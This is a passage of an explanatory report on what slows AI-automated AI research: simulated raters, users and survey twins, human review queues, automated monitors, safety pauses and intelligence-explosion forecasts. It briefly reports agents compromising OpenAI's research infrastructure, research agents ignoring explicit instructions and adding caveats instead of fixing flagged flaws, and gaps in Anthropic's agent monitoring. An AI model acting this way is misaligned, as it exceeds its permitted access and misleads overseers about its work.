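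*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simulated raters could replace human ones in research on training methods. The simulated raters were language models given 13 different prompts, and they cost roughly a fiftieth as much as crowdworkers. They agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, about as often as one person agreed with the others (66%). Dubois and colleagues also trained models by several methods, once with simulated ratings and once with human ones. The two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98, so a researcher could have chosen a method using simulated ratings and then confirmed the choice once with human ratings.

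The researchers also found that simulated raters must not be too consistent. With human ratings, too much optimisation eventually made answers worse, as in Gao's experiment. Simulated ratings reproduced this only after the researchers varied the prompts and flipped a quarter of the choices at random. The problem didn't appear with a single consistent GPT-4 rater, so a team using only that rater would have missed it.

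Model graders are now common, and recent tests show that their verdicts shift easily. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a grader that accepts or rejects answers after reading a few graded examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one benchmark and 19.5 on another. Examples that were mostly rejections did no comparable harm. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but individual verdicts remained unreliable. The bias toward acceptance is a particular risk for research agents, because an agent that tries many versions of a grading prompt and keeps the one with the best results will tend to keep one that inflates them.

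Graders may also favour their own writing. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, though the study had too little data to establish a bias. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. In a company's research loop, such a preference could reward changes that make a new model sound like the grader, whether or not people like the result.

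Checks on simulated raters can miss favouritism. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give kinder feedback to one chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of tests examined in the paper detected it.

### Simulated users

A simulated user for testing an agent that works with people has to carry on a conversation, reveal its goal and react to mistakes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference came from the user.

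The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated user, so its failure rate was about two-fifths lower in the most favourable simulation. The simulated customers made the work easier because they tended to give all their details at once and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people.

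More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. In a small trial, instructions based on the findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The models were also poor at rating the conversations afterwards. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. The benchmark's automatic check did no better, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes. Later audits found faults in the tasks, which may explain some of this gap. The human customers were also playing a part, so a traveller who had really missed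 a flight might differ from the simulations even more.

Inflated success rates can mislead a team comparing agents because the inflation varies. It would do little harm if it were the same for every agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a user study with the shop tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for *Lost in Simulation*. Success rates shifted by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Simulations underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and they were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

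Some improvements would not show up in a test with simulated customers. Suppose a team teaches its agent to ask better questions when a customer is vague. If the simulated customer states the order number, date and reason in the first message, the agent never gets to use the skill, and the team would probably drop the change as useless. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check that the ranking holds.

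### Copies of particular people

A simulation can also be based on a real person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched about 69% of the person's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves. After one interview, the model can answer any number of questions as that person.

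A larger test was less encouraging. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 played "digital twins" of the members of Pew's survey panel. Between 3,398 and 6,700 twins took each of three surveys, according to Pew's *Methodology* (2026). Over nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the panel's by an average of 12 percentage points.

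This is a large error. A random sample of only eleven people would have the same average error on a question that divides the public evenly. Adding people makes such a sample more accurate because their individual differences average out, but adding twins doesn't help because all the twins simulated by one model share its mistakes.

Park's results and Pew's don't strictly conflict. Park's copies had two hours of a person's own words to draw on, and many of Pew's questions concerned current events. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on another study in which twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

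The answers also varied too little. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), 100% of GPT-5.1's twins of the same panel members were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of real adults and 70% of Opus's twins. But on whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, GPT-5.1 was almost exactly right and Opus was far off (25%, compared with 56% of adults). *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. James Bisbee, a political scientist quoted in Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), had shown in 2023 that simulated answers could match the average Democrat and Republican but not the range of views within each party. The missing range may matter more to an AI company than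 the average, because a simulation in which everyone reacts alike won't reveal that a new assistant upsets one user in twenty.

Consistent results can still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from an economics research blog, describes how Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with people and with 21 simulated samples. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own results, but not as good at reproducing people's.

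### Questions nobody has asked people yet

Simulations are least trustworthy when there are no human answers to check them against. The twins in Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) put approval of President Trump at 46% in both January and April 2026, while real approval fell from 37% to 34%. Only 3% of twins had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of adults. Some of the relevant events came after the model's training data ended, but it also missed older developments.

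In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) draws a distinction between election forecasts and simulated polls that explains part of the difficulty. A forecast can use any method, because the vote count will show whether it was right. A poll is supposed to measure what people think now, and a simulated poll replaces that measurement with a guess that nothing will later confirm or refute. AI companies often face this problem, since they want to know how people will react to a model that can do something no earlier model could.

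More human data helps where it exists. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned models on them. On studies left out of training, their best model's answers were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning. They could still be far from it, though, and the studies all came from social science. Records of earlier experiments similarly improved Wang and colleagues' machine learning forecasts.

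### Predicting what an experiment does to people

Researchers often need to know how much two groups differ rather than how each group behaves. For example, to learn whether a warning label makes people check an AI assistant's claims, they show the label to half of the participants and compare the two halves. Simulated participants might get this difference right even if the answers in both halves are unrealistic.

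Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants, in a study that *Nature* published in July 2026. They gave GPT-4 the profile of an imaginary participant, including age, education and party, and the text that a real participant had seen, then asked how the imaginary participant would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and measured sizes of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 can't have seen in training.

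The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. Because the number of participants a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, a team that trusted the simulated effect size would recruit only a quarter of the people it needs. Halving the predictions would correct this only if the factor of two also holds for the team's own kind of trial. Human forecasters overestimated the effects too, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, and the model was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

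Simulation is therefore better suited to choosing which trial to run than to replacing the trial. Under the rule used for forecasts of machine learning experiments, a correlation of 0.85 means that the option predicted to do best delivers about 85% of the best option's advantage over the average. The figure is probably lower for a team comparing wordings of one message, because the 0.85 correlation covers effects from many different experiments, and telling a strong experiment from a weak one is easier than ranking similar wordings.

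Other tests also found that models reproduce the direction of effects better than the details. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, people and models rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without feedback from an AI. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

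Language models that give realistic answers don't necessarily predict treatment effects accurately. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models' answers and predicted effects with the results of an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The realism of the answers was only weakly related to the accuracy of the predicted effects, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predictions worse. A company that wants to simulate trials therefore has to test its simulation against real trials, because testing it against ordinary surveys isn't enough.

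### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

A team doesn't have to choose between a large biased sample and a small accurate one. In prediction-powered inference, people judge a random part of the material, and the difference between their verdicts and the model's shows how far to correct the rest. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the formula for a yes-or-no verdict is

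corrected share = model's share in the large sample − (model's share − people's share in the small sample)

Suppose a model grader compares old and new answers to 10,000 questions and picks the new ones 70% of the time. People and the grader then both judge another 400 comparisons, drawn at random from the same kind of questions.

| | People prefer new | People prefer old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
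| Grader prefers new | 200 | 84 | 284 |
| Grader prefers old | 16 | 100 | 116 |
| Total | 216 | 184 | 400 |

In the small sample, the grader picks the new answers 71% of the time and people pick them 54% of the time. The grader overstates the preference for the new answers by 17 points, so the corrected share is 53% rather than 70%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the team can't be sure that people prefer the new answers at all, though the grader's result alone would have looked like a clear success.

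The correction removes the bias on average, whatever the grader's faults. But it saves few human judgements unless the grader is good. With 400 human choices alone, the standard error would have been 2.5 points, hardly worse than 2.4. An improved version, PPI++, gives the grader's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1 depending on how informative they are, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains. With the best weight, here about 0.55, the 400 choices are worth about 540. If the grader has judged a very large sample, the general rule is

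effective number of human judgements = actual number / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. In the example, *r* is about 0.52, although the grader agrees with people 75% of the time. Halving the human sample takes a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it to a tenth takes 0.95. Very small samples can't support the correction at all, because the estimate of the bias is then mostly noise. The software described in the same work refuses to report results with fewer than 15 human labels. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, offer a tool that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

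Collecting fewer judgements may barely shorten the wait, because raters work in parallel and 400 choices arrive hardly sooner than 540. A project gets faster only if some of its cycles use no human raters and instead reuse a correction from an earlier cycle. That works as long as the grader keeps making the same errors. Gao's experiment showed that training a model to score well with the grader changes those errors, so the team needs a new human sample each time the model has changed much.

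How much time simulation saves depends on how long people take. The ten-cycle project with a fast agent lasted 60.8 days, 20 of them spent waiting for people. If those waits were only for ratings, and people had to check just two of the ten cycles, the project would last 44.8 days. If each cycle needed a four-week trial instead, it would last 321 days with real participants in every cycle and 97 days with simulated participants in eight of them. Simulation could therefore save far more time on long trials than on ratings, but its accuracy for trials is much less certain, because the high correlations come from survey experiments and predictions were much worse for the large studies with field experiments.

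## Waiting for human direction and review

Work on the padded-answers project stopped until the team lead replied, because only he could decide whether the company should pay for a larger training run. Although a simulated rater can predict whether people will like shorter answers, it can't make that spending decision.

### Why an agent stops for a person

An agent may stop to ask a person for direction because its instructions are unclear. If the team lead has only asked for less padding, for example, the agent can't tell whether he would accept a small drop in the coding score. It may also stop because it has reached a dead end and needs a new idea, or because it can't interpret a result. More capable agents should stop less often for these reasons, but they will still have to stop when they need more chips than their budget allows or when the company requires a person's approval.

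People also interrupt agents that haven't asked for anything. In an Anthropic study that Ftrain quotes, only about one in a thousand turns in the coding tool Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. At the time, METR estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's figure measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. It adds that in practice Claude pauses for feedback and users step in, which doesn't happen in METR's tests.

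### How faster agents lengthen the queue

Suppose one person reviews all of a team's requests. Each review takes half an hour on average, so the reviewer can handle at most 16 in an eight-hour day. If requests arrive at random, the average wait follows the same formula as for jobs waiting for chips. It is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review time, where *u* is the share of the day the reviewer spends on reviews.

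| Requests per day | Reviewer's load | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 14.4 | 90% | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 15.2 | 95% | 19 | 9.5 hours |

Going from 14.4 to 15.2 requests a day adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the wait, because a reviewer with so little spare time is slow to catch up after a busy morning. Above 16 requests a day, the reviewer never catches up. At 17.6 a day, the backlog reaches 32 requests after 20 working days, or two full days of reviewing.

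The queue can't grow forever if each agent stops work until it gets an answer. Suppose ten agents share the reviewer, and each works for an average of eight hours between requests. The average wait is then about 26 minutes. If the agents become 50 times faster, each works for less than ten minutes between requests, the reviewer is always busy, and the average wait rises to 4.3 hours. A round of work, waiting and review falls from 8.9 hours to 5, so the agents complete only 1.8 times as many rounds.

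Adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait at 14.4 requests a day from 4.5 hours to about 8 minutes, if both reviewers can answer any request. Companies can often organise code review this way, but not decisions that depend on what one particular team lead wants.

### How often agents need people at OpenAI and Anthropic

Agents at OpenAI still need frequent help with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours. Over half of those that agents completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. The figure is a rough guide to *h*, the share of cycles that need a person, but it doesn't measure *w*, the time the agent then waits.

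The number of agents per person is rising quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. Agents with questions therefore have to wait more often while a researcher answers other agents.

Agents have also removed some waits for human help. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI staff say agents are very good at this troubleshooting. But high-level planning is still a tiny part of what agents write, and people set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale a system up. Fortune (2026) describes the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI wants to build by March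 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

Anthropic measures automation on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records such as Slack messages, so the exact share is uncertain. The index also doesn't measure delay, so a task counts as led by Claude even if Claude has to wait two days for its supervisor.

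A newer investigation suggests that such waits haven't stopped research from speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that people still controlled the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, and that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to prevent further progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how long agents waited for people. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a response reproduced in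 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

### What happens when code outgrows its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed measurements of the code-review bottleneck that Anthropic reported. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other engineers normally review before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

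When the company reached its target after ten months, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. If reviewers had previously been at 45% of their capacity, doubling the load would have made the average wait eleven times as long.

The observed delays were much smaller. He and colleagues found that pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The company avoided a long queue mostly by having people review less. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the number of pull requests also tripled, about nine times as many went without any human review. People commented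 on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment as before.

The lighter review did no obvious damage. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these short-term measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain, so the study can't show whether the old reviews were partly unnecessary or whether dropping them will cause problems later. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so most companies would probably see a smaller increase in code.

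Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Review may be one reason for the gap, but some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

### Working longer without a check

The most direct way to reduce waiting is to let agents work longer before anyone looks at the result. The drawback is that mistakes go unnoticed for longer, and the agent keeps building on them. Suppose a check takes *c* hours, including the wait, and the agent makes a serious mistake once every *M* hours on average. If each check finds any mistake and the agent has to redo everything since then, the best interval between checks is roughly

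interval = √(2*cM*)

If the agent makes a mistake every 40 hours and each check takes five hours, it should work for 20 hours between checks, and a mistake will go unnoticed for about ten hours on average. If a check took only one hour, the best interval would be about nine hours. When an overloaded reviewer makes checks take longer, it therefore makes sense to check less often, even though mistakes are found later. A more reliable agent can also work longer between checks, but making mistakes a quarter as often only doubles the interval.

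In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two AI agents that worked for six days with nobody checking the direction of their research. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and received the central question of an unpublished conference paper, $3,000 for model use and extra credits for chips. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers criticised their choice of data and experiments and found that their conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

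Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Someone who checked then could have objected with 134 of the 144 hours left. The agents also misjudged their resources, leaving more than half of their model budget unspent although their papers fell short of their own standards. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, the result fits OpenAI's figures, which also come from a period when agents could do much of the work but often needed correction along the way.

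### Guessing the answer and grouping questions

While an agent waits for the team lead to answer a question, it can continue with the answer it thinks most likely. If the guess is right, the agent loses no time. If the guess is wrong, the agent discards the work and has wasted some chip time, but it is no further behind than if it had waited. This only works for steps the agent can undo, which rules out releasing a model or spending most of the project's budget on one run.

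The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that it is easier for AI companies to train a model to guess what a researcher wants than to train a complete AI researcher. A model could learn this by working with the researcher over time, and companies can collect examples by recording how their own staff work. The post also suggests having models monitor experiments and flag anything that looks wrong, so people don't have to watch the runs.

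Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step. In Anthropic's tests, as summarised by gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But a better research step isn't always what the team lead wants, for example if he needs the chips for another project. An agent's wrong guesses are also easy to miss if it doesn't list them. The agents in Kirgis's study ignored explicit instructions about paper length and how much time to spend exploring, so a written request doesn't guarantee that the agent is doing what the person asked.

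Grouping questions reduces the reviewer's work as well as the number of waits. Suppose the reviewer spends 20 minutes of each half-hour review recalling the project and 10 minutes answering the question. Reviewing four questions together then takes one hour instead of two. If every agent on a team with 14.4 questions a day grouped them in fours, the reviewer's load would fall from 90% to 45%. Each group would wait about 49 minutes on average, compared with a total of 18 hours for four questions sent separately. The benefit is smaller if the questions come up at different times, because the agent has to hold the first until it has the fourth. If the second question depends on the answer to the first, the agent can't group them.

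### Automated review

An AI reviewer can respond within minutes and check far more work than people can. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects AI to eventually write and review scientific papers, because one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Whether relying on AI reviewers is acceptable depends on what they miss.

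Experience with AI peer review is mixed. In a trial, the AAAI conference on AI added AI reviews to its human reviews, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful. But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers in Nature-family journals with the help of 45 scientists. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. A company that adds a second and third AI reviewer therefore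 gets much less than three independent checks, and if the agent that did the work runs on a similar model, the reviewers may miss the same errors it did.

Agents also don't always fix the errors they find. Kirgis's agents sent their papers to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the problems the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their results instead of changing the research. A human supervisor could have told them to start again after the first few rejections.

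Companies can combine the two by using AI to decide which cases people should see. According to Mint, an automated monitor at Anthropic screens every agent action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it analysed over a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks and passes the 50 most urgent to people. Hardly any agent has to wait for a person under this arrangement, but people see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and none of the problems that both systems miss. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) add in *When AI Builds AI* that automated research would probably produce fewer results that people can follow, which would make later human checks harder too.

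### Delays that companies choose

Companies and regulators impose some waits deliberately. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, early evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities led to more restrictions. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the restrictions delayed Astra research but left total throughput almost unchanged.

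OpenAI went further in September 2026 by proposing to require safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. Agents could run many of the tests and draft the argument, so part of this delay would shrink as they got faster. The rest would remain if the rules required human review of the case or a minimum observation period.

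A fixed delay matters more as everything else speeds up. The ten-cycle project took 100 days at first, and 7.9 days with a fast agent and all five improvements. A two-week safety review at the end would raise those totals to 114 and 21.9 days, reducing the speed-up from 12.7 times to 5.2 times. Judged only on speed, the review would be the faster project's main bottleneck, since it would take up almost two-thirds of the time, but shortening it would leave less time to find problems. Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this time is already shrinking, because each new model helps build the next one sooner.

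Anthropic has linked some of its safeguards to the speed of research. Rodriguez explains that by the time AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. If research reaches that speed before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic will have to slow down or break its own plan. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development that companies and countries could verify. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it argued that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead.

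## How fast AI progress would become

In the ten-cycle example, an agent that thinks 50 times faster cut the project from 100 days to 60.8, but the numbers were invented. Researchers have measured how much experiment time a good agent can save and how often agents need people, so we can redo the calculation with those measurements.

### The example with measured values

On TasteVal, the benchmark of experimental taste, the best model matched the experts' scores using 2.3 times less chip time. If the fast agent cuts the project's 40 days of experiments by the same factor, the experiments take 17.4 days and the whole project takes 38.2 days, a speed-up of 2.6. The factor suits the example because TasteVal's chip hours run one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware.

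Waiting for people now takes up 20 of the 38.2 days. OpenAI's agents needed help at least once in over half of the longer tasks they completed, so current agents might need a person in roughly half of the cycles. At that rate, the project would take 28.2 days. If better agents needed a person in only a quarter of the cycles, it would take 23.2 days, a 4.3-fold speed-up.

| Compute multiplier | Person in every cycle | Person in half | Person in a quarter |
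|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no saving) | 60.8 days (1.6×) | 50.8 days (2.0×) | 45.8 days (2.2×) |
| 1.15 | 55.6 days (1.8×) | 45.6 days (2.2×) | 40.6 days (2.5×) |
| 2.3 | 38.2 days (2.6×) | 28.2 days (3.5×) | 23.2 days (4.3×) |
| 4.37 | 30.0 days (3.3×) | 20.0 days (5.0×) | 15.0 days (6.7×) |

The rows for 1.15 and 4.37 use the two ends of TasteVal's 95% interval. The first row may be the right one for large training runs, because TasteVal's experiments all fit on one chip and nobody has tested whether the saving carries over to larger runs.

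An agent that can predict a result on TasteVal doesn't need to run the experiment, so its multiplier already includes the time saved by skipping runs. Halving the experiment time again because the agent can predict half of the results would give 14.5 days and a speed-up of 6.9, but it would count that saving twice.

The speed-up estimate only partly accounts for wrong predictions. On TasteVal they waste chip hours, which lowers the multiplier, but the agent never has to wait for a team lead's reply. If wrong predictions also add two cycles to the project, it takes 27.8 days instead of 23.2, and the speed-up falls to 3.6.

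Better taste alone would soon stop helping much. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will be about 37 in a year. The project would then take 21.9 days with a person in every cycle, and 20 of those days would be spent waiting for people. With a person in a quarter of the cycles, it would take 6.9 days.

### Faster research and accelerating research

AI also improves because companies use more chips. A common rough assumption is that half of recent progress came from chips and half from software. If software research became 4.3 times as fast, as in the example project, and the supply of chips kept growing as before, overall progress would be about 2.7 times as fast.

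The company would then make 2.7 years of progress each year, but the pace wouldn't rise further. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

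The condition comes from the research formula in the discussion of parallel work, where λ stands for the benefit of extra researchers and β for the rising difficulty of new ideas. If AI does all the research and the number of agents rises in step with software quality *A*, then

growth rate of software ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

and progress accelerates if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* is less than 1, even complete automation gives only a temporary boost.

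*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of *r* from earlier work on three areas of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals together span about 0.4 to 3.2. With average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is today's pace, the first nine take about 17 months in total. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

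The calculation is also sensitive to λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated effort should make the gain less than twofold. With a λ of 0.6 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. The calculation also leaves out limits on experiments and data. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing fast, so *r* would probably be lower if that growth stopped.

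### Years of progress in one year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts probabilities on the size of such an acceleration. It starts from a scenario that Forethought's interviewers had described to five researchers, in which there are 30 fast copies of every employee.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
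|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The simulation keeps the number of chips constant, so all the progress has to come from software. Three years of AI progress therefore means six years of software progress. The forecast is cautious in this respect, because companies would probably keep adding chips.

The forecast depends on how much software progress speeds up at first, whether it then accelerates, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden let the initial speed-up range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Several methods gave estimates between 10 and 28, but they chose a lower median to be conservative, partly out of concern that weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. They estimate that training efficiency could improve by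 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching the limit, and describe that range as a massive uncertainty.

Their median for *r* is 1.2, which also depends heavily on judgement. They began with 1.4, based on image recognition data. They raised it to 4 because better software makes agents more capable as well as more numerous, and because developers improve models after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 1.2, mostly because the scenario has no growth in chips and because improvements should get harder to find. Both adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

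Waiting affects the forecast mainly through the initial speed-up. If software progress then continued at a constant pace, it would have to be six times as fast as before to fit three years of AI progress into one. Under the two-input formula used earlier, 900 times as much thinking produces that pace only if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiment compute is at least about 0.75. Allowing for duplicated work among the copies raises this minimum to nearly 0.8. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, but their range for the initial speed-up includes values much lower than that assumption gives.

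AI companies appear to have enough chips to do the required amount of thinking. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If expert-level agents cost no more to run than today's, that would be enough for the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. But a company wouldn't want to use all its chips for thinking, because chips that are running agents can't run experiments at the same time.

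The forecast also assumes that research never pauses for people to understand the results, check that a model is safe or consider legal risks. In the hundred-day example, removing these pauses cuts the time from 38.2 days to 18.2. The 60% figure therefore applies to a company that has automated both its researchers and the team leads who decide what to run.

### The time for one trip round the loop

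As research speeds up, training runs have to get shorter or they will hold up everything else. Davidson and Houlden added this constraint to a second version of their simulation. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, the company has to halve the length of a training run, which uses up one doubling of software quality. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, at 57% with the rule and 56% without it. In a typical simulation in which progress accelerates, it takes about five doublings of software quality to double the pace, so needing a sixth makes little difference. The rule also softens the later slowdown, because training runs can get longer again.

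But this assumes that better software can always shorten a run. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-month run has to fit into nine days. The earlier reinforcement learning example takes 11.6 days regardless of the number of chips. A better algorithm might shorten it by needing fewer updates or shorter attempts, but one that only reduces the amount of calculation wouldn't help once the updates themselves determine how long the run takes.

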